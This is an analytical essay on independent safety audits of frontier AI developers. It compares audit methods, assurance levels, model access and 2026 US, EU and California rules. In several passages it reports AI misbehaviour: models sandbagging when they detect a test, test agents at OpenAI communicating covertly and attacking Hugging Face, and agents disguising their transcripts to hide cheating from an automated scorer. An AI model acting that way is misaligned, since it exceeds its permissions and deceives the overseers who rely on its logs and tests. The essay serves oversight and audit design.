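Homewood and colleagues wrote the first detailed guide to voluntary compliance reviews of safety frameworks, comparing six kinds of firm that could conduct them. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) know how to review compliance and handle confidential information but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, have the opposite strengths. The obvious solution is for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire an evaluation firm as a subcontractor.

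The guide also rates the Big Four highly for public reputation, but PwC's favourable reports on Facebook show that reputation is a poor substitute for checking the work. It lists legal privilege as an advantage of using a law firm. Privilege may benefit the company, but it could also keep the findings from the regulator and the public.

The reviewer could draw on four kinds of information:

- Structural information describes how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes and managers' signed statements.
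- Procedural information covers how the company turns those intentions into routines, such as process documents and approval emails.
- Operational information comes from watching people work, interviewing staff and reading their messages.
- Technical information includes system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests of the models.

The reviewer could rate compliance by grading each promise in the framework as the company wrote it. This takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. A more precise method is to turn each promise into specific controls. For example, a company may promise to keep its safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after launch. The controls might require it to name two people to monitor the safety case and to review the threats every quarter. The reviewer can then test whether the company did both.

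A third method scores each process for maturity on a five-point scale. A company that promised to forecast when its models will become dangerous would score one if it rarely made forecasts, and three if it made them consistently and managers used them. Three is often the pass mark. This method encourages improvement, but the company has to define several levels, whereas a compliance review needs only one.

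The guide combines these choices into three packages, and a company can mix them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Rating | Framework as written | A few controls for key promises | A detailed set of controls |
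| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately | Publish a summary and share detailed results privately |
| Response to failures | No delay to any work | Delay some work until a few key areas comply | Delay some work until a wider set of key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist package would repeat much of what went wrong at Facebook under the 2012 order. An accounting firm would read charts, minutes and managers' statements, and the public would learn only that it had done so. The FTC's 2020 rule against relying primarily on management's assertions would probably disallow most of the findings. The guide acknowledges that structural information gives limited assurance, and offers the package as a cheap way to begin. A company might learn something from the review,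 but announcing it without the result could mislead outsiders into assuming the result was good.

Even the comprehensive package has a weak response to failures. A company could delay a release only over findings it agrees with, so a disputed finding might have no effect. A committee of independent directors would judge such disputes better than the managers who want to release the model.

### From privacy controls to AI controls

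Many of the tests for a privacy programme also suit an AI developer's safety programme. The table matches controls like Facebook's to their AI equivalents. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

| Privacy control | AI equivalent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review before launch | Capability tests and sign-off before internal or public deployment | Compare the date of approval with the first use in the system logs |
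| Incident reports | AI incident log | Take alerts from the monitoring system and look for each one in the log |
| Limits on which staff can see user data | Protection of model weights | Compare accounts that can copy weights with current jobs, and try to copy a dummy file from an account without permission |
| Register of products | Inventory of models, including unreleased ones | Compare it with records of what the company's computer chips were running |
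| Testing a revised safeguard separately | Retesting after a change to filters, instructions or tools | Compare the settings in the test with those in live use |

The inventory needs particular care because a developer runs many more models than the public sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An assessor could correctly conclude that the best-known product is safe and still miss a riskier model that only employees use.

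The incident log should include near misses, because severe AI failures, like explosions at refineries, should be too rare to use as a measure of safety. For example, the log should include any failed attempt by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) to enter a system it has no permission to use. An assessor who finds such attempts in the monitoring data but not in the log has found a gap in the company's reporting, even though no harm occurred.

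### An example with 12 internal deployments

Suppose a developer's framework requires capability tests and a senior safety officer's signature before employees use a new model in their work. The company's register lists 12 internal deployments in the past year, and each has a complete file of test results. With so few, the assessor can check every deployment instead of taking a sample.

The assessor first checks that there were only 12 models. It searches the company's computing cluster records for every model that answered employees' requests or ran automated tasks, and finds the same 12. For each one, it takes the date of first use from the usage log and the date of approval from the approval system, including the history of any edits.

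Eleven of the models were approved before their first use. The other finished its tests on 3 March, went into use on 10 March and was approved on 19 March. Employees therefore used it for nine days without approval, which the test file alone would not have shown.

The company replies that the early users were still testing the model. The assessor checks the 40 accounts that used it in those nine days. Six belong to the testing team and 34 to engineers who were using the model to write code for other products.

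The safety officer approved the model on condition that it could not change the code of live products, but the logs show that it could do so from the first day. The model therefore ran for nine days without a safeguard that the officer considered necessary. To judge whether the delay mattered, the assessor should find out what the model changed during that time and whether anyone checked those changes.

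The cause is that engineers can start any model as soon as its files reach the cluster, because the cluster has no link to the approval system. The company should set the cluster to block any model without a recorded approval, and the assessor can test the fix by trying to start such a model.

The assessor checked every deployment, so the result for the past year has no sampling error. It is a much weaker guide to next year, because one failure in 12 deployments is consistent with an underlying failure rate as high as about 34 per cent.

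An adequacy review would also look at what the tests measured. Suppose they covered only whether the model could help outsiders build weapons or attack computers. A model that writes the company's own code could also insert a hidden flaw or copy files it should not. The company could have approved all 12 models on time without examining those risks.

### Four levels of assurance

The assessor in the example had logs, approval records and access to the computing cluster. Many outside testers of AI models have had much less. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost figures are their rough estimates. An API is an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model.

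| Level | Time | Access | Confidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Can find glaring problems, but takes most of the company's statements at face value | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Parts of the models' inner workings; samples of training and test logs; computing records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Can find negligence and gaps between policy and practice, but may miss hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
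| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Can find most concealment, but may miss deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; checks on the hardware; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Can find deliberate deception by a well-funded company, but may miss an entirely new method | Several million dollars a year |

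They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This second group could be defined as companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, after some work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with heavy investment.

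An AAL-1 audit would fail the same FTC rule, because it is not until AAL-2 that auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields would not call AAL-1 an audit. They include it because it is better than a company's assessment of itself and matches the best of what outside testers had been doing. That is a fair reason to start there, but calling a three-week test of one system an audit does not mean that anybody has checked the company.

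AAL-4 is meant for situations in which nobody can assume the company is honest, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. For most purposes, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters more. It lets the auditor rerun some of the company's own tests, read the records of release decisions, and ask staff whether they follow the written procedure.

The people who proposed the scheme have an interest in the growth of auditing. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits, and several co-authors belong to organisations that test AI systems. These interests don't make the levels wrong, but the levels rest on expert judgement. A useful trial would have separate teams audit the same company, one at AAL-1 and the other at AAL-2, and compare their findings.

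### Models that change between tests

Unlike a privacy control, which can stay the same for a year, an AI system may change several times in a week. Developers can alter its behaviour without training a new model, for example by rewriting its standing instructions, relaxing a filter or connecting it to a search engine. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. If an assessor tests a model with a strict filter on Monday and the developer relaxes the filter before the report is published on Friday, the report will accurately describe a system that is no longer in use.

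Auditors should state which model version and settings each finding applies to, and the finding should lapse when these change in a way that matters. At AAL-2, the auditor would also build a statistical profile of the tested model's answers to check that the model in public use is the same one.

Annual reports are too slow for some parts of the programme and adequate for others. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the settings and behaviour of live systems. The assessor would still have to decide which changes invalidate an earlier finding. If every edit to a filter did so, no finding would last, but if the company decided which edits were minor, it could continue to rely on an old favourable result.

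### Models that may recognise a test

An AI model could perform worse on a dangerous task when it appears to be under test, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, because their software detected the test and cut pollution while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software, but a model could learn to sandbag during training without anyone at the company intending it, so interviewing honest employees might not reveal it.

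An auditor who can only send a model questions and read the answers has little chance of noticing sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do during a test. At AAL-2, the auditor would look for sandbagging partly by examining the model's internal activity, though no method can yet show for certain whether it is happening. The auditor can also make tests resemble ordinary work and compare the results with logs of real use. A model that refuses every harmful request in a test but complies with some in live use has failed, regardless of why its behaviour differs.

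An assessor can learn about a company's privacy reviews from a random sample because reading a file doesn't change it. A model, however, may behave differently when it detects a test. If it does, a clean result may not show how the model behaves in ordinary use, and running ten times as many similar tests won't fix that.

### Few agreed standards

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that there are no technical standards for testing the capabilities of frontier models, so outside assessors design their tests differently and readers struggle to compare the results.

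As one remedy, an assessor can repeat the developer's own tests. This can expose mistakes such as a faulty scoring method or a result that changes with slight rewording. The forum suggests focusing on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

Checking a test result is harder than checking a count of privacy reviews, because the same model can give different answers when the test is repeated. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model succeeds in more than 20 per cent of attempts at a task. The developer records 8 successes in 50 attempts (16 per cent), and the assessor records 12 in 50 (24 per cent). The results fall on opposite sides of the limit, but a gap of that size would often arise by chance. The developer and assessor should agree in advance on the number of attempts and on how far below the limit a result must be to pass.

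Repeating a badly designed test also doesn't fix it, so the forum proposes a methodology review, in which specialists check whether a test measures the intended danger. Hacking exercises, for example, may reward puzzle-solving more than the ability to attack a real network. An adequacy review already includes this check, which works best early, while the developer can still change the test.

### Giving assessors access without leaking the model

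An assessor of an AI developer may need access to a model's weights or to a version of it without safety filters, and a leak of either could be dangerous. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

A taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, discussed these risks with 39 experts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, the assessor can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the model's weights, design and training data.

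The taskforce judged permission to alter a model's internals to be the riskiest kind of access, because an intruder could remove the safeguards or plant a hidden weakness. Sending requests and reading test results ranked lowest, but neither is harmless. A competitor could use a very large number of answers to train an imitation, and a list of failed safety tests tells an attacker where to start. These ratings are expert opinions, and the taskforce wants real incident data to refine them. Its proposed protections include the following:

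| Risk | Technical protection | Procedure | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | A secure environment that blocks exports | Screen the assessor's staff and log their sessions | Require the assessor to destroy data afterwards |
| Accidental leak | Software that stops sensitive data leaving | Train staff in security | Require notice of any incident |
| Stolen login details | Physical security keys | Watch for unusual activity | Check the assessor's own security before granting access |
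| Access that continues after the work ends | Accounts that expire automatically | Use a checklist when staff leave | Set a fixed end date |

Banks and their auditors will recognise most of this. When the taskforce reported, however, AI developers had no shared international standard for outside access, so each assessor had to negotiate its own terms. The taskforce wants common names for access levels, shared rules for granting and ending access, and regular updates as companies report security incidents.

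The Frontier Model Forum proposes that assessors prove they can protect secrets before they receive any, and that they then receive only the minimum information necessary. Requiring proof is reasonable, but whether the limit on information is reasonable depends on who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, it can withhold records that would reveal a problem the assessor didn't know to ask about. The forum represents developers and Google supported the RUSI project, so it is unsurprising that the forum and the project both focus heavily on leaks.

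The assessor could instead see a wide range of the company's material but take very little of it off site. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops, and that only part of the team sees the most sensitive material. Such an arrangement would have let researchers study LLaMA without receiving a copy of the model. Software can also let two parties run a test without either seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models and not in live use.

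The proposals conflict over whether the developer may monitor the assessor. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review patterns in the assessor's requests, which could expose theft. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the developer from observing the tests, because it could train its next model to pass them. An independent third party could hold the session logs and open them only if there were signs of a breach.

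Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Security is sometimes a good reason, but a company that rejects every secure arrangement it is offered is probably protecting something other than its model weights.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine what the agents had done and why.

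METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, the text that a model generates as it works through a task.

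OpenAI had planned only one visit, of two days. It invited the team back after the first report raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and again after the second noted that the data was incomplete. The return visits gave the investigators a broader set of transcripts. On the third visit, they also learned that a word in the messages referred to an agent, not to a project phase as they had thought.

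METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, which is within the estimated price range of an entire AAL-1 audit. Refusing a fee removes one incentive to be lenient, but OpenAI could still decline to invite METR back, just as a polluting plant in Gujarat could decline to rehire an honest auditor. METR depends on good relationships with developers and admits that the fear of discouraging future invitations affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

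OpenAI also set the scope. The investigators looked mainly at a single week, and could not examine earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's systems, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. Their report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it is neither a compliance review nor an adequacy review, and it contains very little information about OpenAI's safety programme.

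OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas the private version had more than 100. As a safeguard, METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers of the redacted Facebook assessments had no such statement from the assessor, and adding one would take almost no effort.

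METR also reported limits in its evidence. OpenAI's data left out a small part of the agents' activity, and there was too much material for three people to read. To read every transcript during their six days on site, each would have had to finish about 72 very long ones a day. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though they described those agents as often unreliable. Future assessors will probably also have to rely on AI agents. They can measure the risk of errors by reading a random sample themselves and reporting how often the agents were wrong.

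The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had disguised some of what it did, though only on a small scale. The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and were trying to hide that they had cheated. Before relying on a log, an assessor at an AI developer therefore has to check whether the model could alter it, and compare it with a second record that the model cannot access.

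The incident also exposes a possible gap in the control table. The agents were part of a test, so a rule requiring approval before deployment might not have applied to them. An assessor should include large test runs in the inventory of models in use, and check that someone approved the agents' permissions before each run.

A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted full editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The reader fairly described what was missing, but without OpenAI's invitation the public would have had to rely much more on the company's own account.

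METR has since called for independent investigations of why AI agents misbehave, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing the basic facts from a narrower inquiry.

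## Who requires AI safety audits, who pays and who sees the results

OpenAI decided whether METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack, how long the researchers stayed and how much they could publish. US developers can mostly still make these decisions themselves. Illinois has passed the first state law that requires the largest developers to hire an outside auditor, but the duty does not begin until 2028.

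### The rules in December 2026

The table compares the main rules and proposals with the FTC's 2020 order against Facebook. "Open" means the answer depends on the text Congress passes.

| | Binds developers? | Who approves the auditor | Guaranteed access | Relying on management | Who receives the report | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Developer chooses, within rules on competence and independence | All materials reasonably necessary | Left to auditing standards | Developer; the public gets a summary | State can seek penalties for violations of the law |
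| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | State agency designates verifiers and registers auditors | None under SB 813 | No rule in SB 813 | Left to the contract under SB 813 | No penalty under SB 813; courts may consider the audit |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in the AI Act | Developer chooses, using the code's criteria | Enough access to test the model | No ban, but evaluators test the model directly | EU's AI Office, through the developer's own report | EU can demand fixes, restrict the model or fine the developer under the AI Act |
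| FRONTIER Act | Not unless Congress passes it | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| White House accord | No | Company chooses | None | No rule | Independent board committee | Committee ensures repairs; no penalty |
| Facebook order (2020) | Yes, for 20 years | Independent directors and FTC official | Everything relevant that is not privileged | Barred as the main basis for a finding | Directors and FTC | FTC can seek penalties or tougher terms |

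The Illinois law comes closest of the AI rules to a regulator-ordered assessment. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes.

The law has stricter financial rules than the Facebook order. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor and the developer can have no financial interest in each other apart from the audit fee, which cannot depend on the result. This might exclude an accounting firm that earns millions from the same developer for other work, although a court could decide that "financial interest" means only things like shares and loans. The developer still hires the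 auditor every year, so it can replace one that wrote a harsh report.

Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) says it covers compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, while Skadden says it covers all the duties in the Act. On the narrower reading, the auditor might never check whether a developer reported its critical safety incidents, which is a separate duty. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor also needs to decide only whether the developer has substantially complied, so it could excuse some missed steps.

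On either reading, the audit is mainly a compliance review. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company. But each developer writes its own rules on those subjects, so a developer with weak rules could still pass.

The public will see very little of the audit's results. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. It would be safer for the auditor to write this summary, because a developer writing its own may soften the findings, as Facebook did with Protiviti's.

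Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A company that has raised tens of billions of dollars could easily pay that. But failure to hire an auditor would at least be simple to prove, unlike the vague failings over which the FTC lost the LabMD case.

California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, regulate the auditors instead. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, and must consider factors including conflicts of interest, false statements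 in audit reports and poor record-keeping.

A developer might still want an audit to help its legal defence. SB 813 makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by a model. This avoids the danger, raised in the LifeLock dissent, of treating a clean report as a complete defence.

SB 813 requires each verifier to send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes to its governance or funding. The report does not have to include what the verifier found at any developer. The agency will struggle to spot a lenient verifier if it never sees the audits.

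AB 1405 adds a state register of AI auditors. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises an earlier version, which restricted audits of a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. Industry associations opposed the bill in 2025, according to an analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed both AB 1405 and SB 813 by the time Newsom signed AB 1405. Their support committed them to little, since SB 813 does not require any developer to undergo an audit.

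The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused. Signatories must have qualified outsiders test their models and must send any available reports from those outsiders to the EU's AI Office. They are exempt from outside testing in some cases, such as when they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the AI Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code requires outside evaluators to test the model, but not to check whether staff followed the company's safety framework.

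The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would go further than any of these. An independent organisation would have to decide whether a developer's safety protocols were rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is an adequacy review, so the government would first have to say how much risk was acceptable. OpenAI supports the requirement for outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

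### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text, which describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into other systems.
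- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator carries out its own assessment of whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Facebook order has much the same structure, but the accord is stronger on repairs. The accord requires a board committee to ensure that the company fixes the problems, while the order only requires Facebook's managers to review their repair plans with the directors.

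The accord is much weaker in other ways. The National Law Review points out that it sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing method and no duty to publish the results. The company can dismiss an auditor it dislikes. The auditor has no right to see documents or interview staff, and may rely entirely on what managers say. The accord also sets no deadline, so a company that hired its first auditor in 2029 could claim to have kept its promise.

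The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what those controls are meant to do. PwC's reports on Facebook had the same weakness.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but breaking it carries no penalty. The FTC may be able to enforce part of it indirectly, because its cases against Facebook relied on broken public promises, and the signatories have publicly committed to these controls and audits. If a signatory told customers that outsiders had checked its controls when nobody had, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC would have a much harder case against a company that hired a friendly auditor for a week, because the accord does not define what counts as an assessment.

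The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now the companies that will be assessed are also writing the rules for the assessments. The accord suggests that lawmakers might eventually turn its four steps into law.

### Promises to let evaluators in

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the more specific promise to embed independent evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside the company for an extended period. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly made the same pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that both companies promised the evaluators access like an employee's.

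Anthropic began with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will test Anthropic's safeguards and whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profit evaluators that planned to use their own funds.

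Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent evaluator because it has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. A damaging report could hurt its own sales as well as its relationship with a client. Faculty may do excellent work, but readers of its findings should know about the partnership.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, before announcing its own embedded evaluators, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators.

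CNBC reports that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was close to signing contracts with assessors.

Both sides could be partly right, since an employee who tells an evaluator something important may also be breaking a confidentiality rule. It depends on what the employees said and whether OpenAI had approved the conversations. A similar dispute under the Facebook order would be clearer, because Facebook could hardly punish someone for carrying out the duty to disclose material facts to the assessor. OpenAI's employees cannot cite a similar duty.

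California's existing frontier AI law protects some employees who report dangers, and Wilson Sonsini notes that they can sue over retaliation. But the protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it probably would not cover a private conversation with METR.

Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, employees may now be less willing to speak to evaluators. A company could reassure its employees by publishing a list of what they may tell an embedded evaluator without asking a manager, and by promising not to try to find out who shared anything on it.

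### What OpenAI signed in November

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives each organisation's task and the main limits that critics identified.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Can speak freely only with approved staff; OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
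| Goodfire | Study models' internal activity during training and help correct unwanted behaviour | OpenAI promises "deep access" without defining it |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Sees only approved models and documents, and speaks only with approved researchers |

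OpenAI is giving these assessors more access than most outside testers have had. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that, depending on the evaluation, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, whereas METR spent six days there in the summer.

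OpenAI's assessors still have much less access than its employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

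Some of the limits are defensible. Slack contains personal messages and commercial plans unrelated to safety, which an assessor of training data may not need to read. But the assessor could search a copy with the personal channels removed. The FTC's assessor at Facebook also has no explicit right to read internal chat, though Facebook must supply relevant messages that are not privileged.

The rule on employees is harder to defend after the dismissals. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who suspects a manager of hiding a failed test therefore could not discuss it with Apollo without the company knowing. The rule may stop trade secrets leaking in casual talk, but it also discourages the people an assessor most needs to hear from. An approved list that covered everyone in the relevant teams would keep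 most of the benefit and do much less harm.

NPR also reports that assessors who learn something informally can ask OpenAI for an official statement about it. This gives OpenAI a chance to correct mistakes, but assessors should still check the statement against the logs, as they would any other statement by management.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. A background check is reasonable for anyone who will handle unreleased models, but the power to reject someone for any reason would let OpenAI exclude a researcher who had criticised it.

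Unlike the others, Goodfire will help OpenAI fix unwanted behaviour during training, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This could improve safety more than any report, but someone else should later judge whether the fixes worked.

The public will probably see less than OpenAI does. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote a public version after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. A board committee could safely read the private version and, under the accord, should receive it.

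Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's September pledge. That seems right. OpenAI described the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which promises far less. The agreements look generous compared with the accord, but they seem to deliver only part of what Altman pledged.

### What California's expert group recommended

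California has started to consider taking some of these decisions away from developers. In September, Newsom asked four experts to advise on stronger safety laws: the former White House officials Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, the Stanford professor Rob Reich and the Johns Hopkins professor Gillian Hadfield. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them on a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom released in November.

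According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could then repeat part of a verifier's work and compare the results, which would close the gap in SB 813.

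CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes several other proposals:

- The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise.
- It should consider assigning verifiers to developers, instead of letting developers choose them.
- Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.
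- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.
- A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a public computing service.

If the surcharge were a percentage of the audit fee, it could discourage thorough audits, because a developer would pay a larger surcharge on a thorough $1 million audit than on a superficial $300,000 one. A charge based on the developer's revenue or computing power would raise the same money without making thorough audits more expensive.

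The report also recommends letting the state shut down a model immediately in an emergency. UA.News says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the developer could challenge the order in court. An assessor might supply that evidence, so its findings could have even greater consequences than under the FTC's proposed pause on Meta's launches. An ordinary weakness in the programme would not trigger a shutdown.

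None of these recommendations has legal force. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

A lawsuit might produce a binding assessment sooner. In the same week in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. ITPro reports that he cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". California could demand an outside auditor in any settlement, as 29 states did with Meta over harm to children. It could also set rules on access and evidence for OpenAI alone, without waiting for new legislation.

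### Would licensed verifiers compete to be lenient?

SB 813 lets even a licensed verifier charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the verifier may still want to please the company to get another contract the next year.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the independent policy analyst Keller Scholl compares this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The agencies had government approval, but penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten their survival. An agency that turned down the business would have lost customers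 immediately.

Scholl criticises a plan by Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, in which the government would set safety standards and license competing verifiers. Developers who chose to take part would receive some protection from lawsuits. He expects the verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and price.

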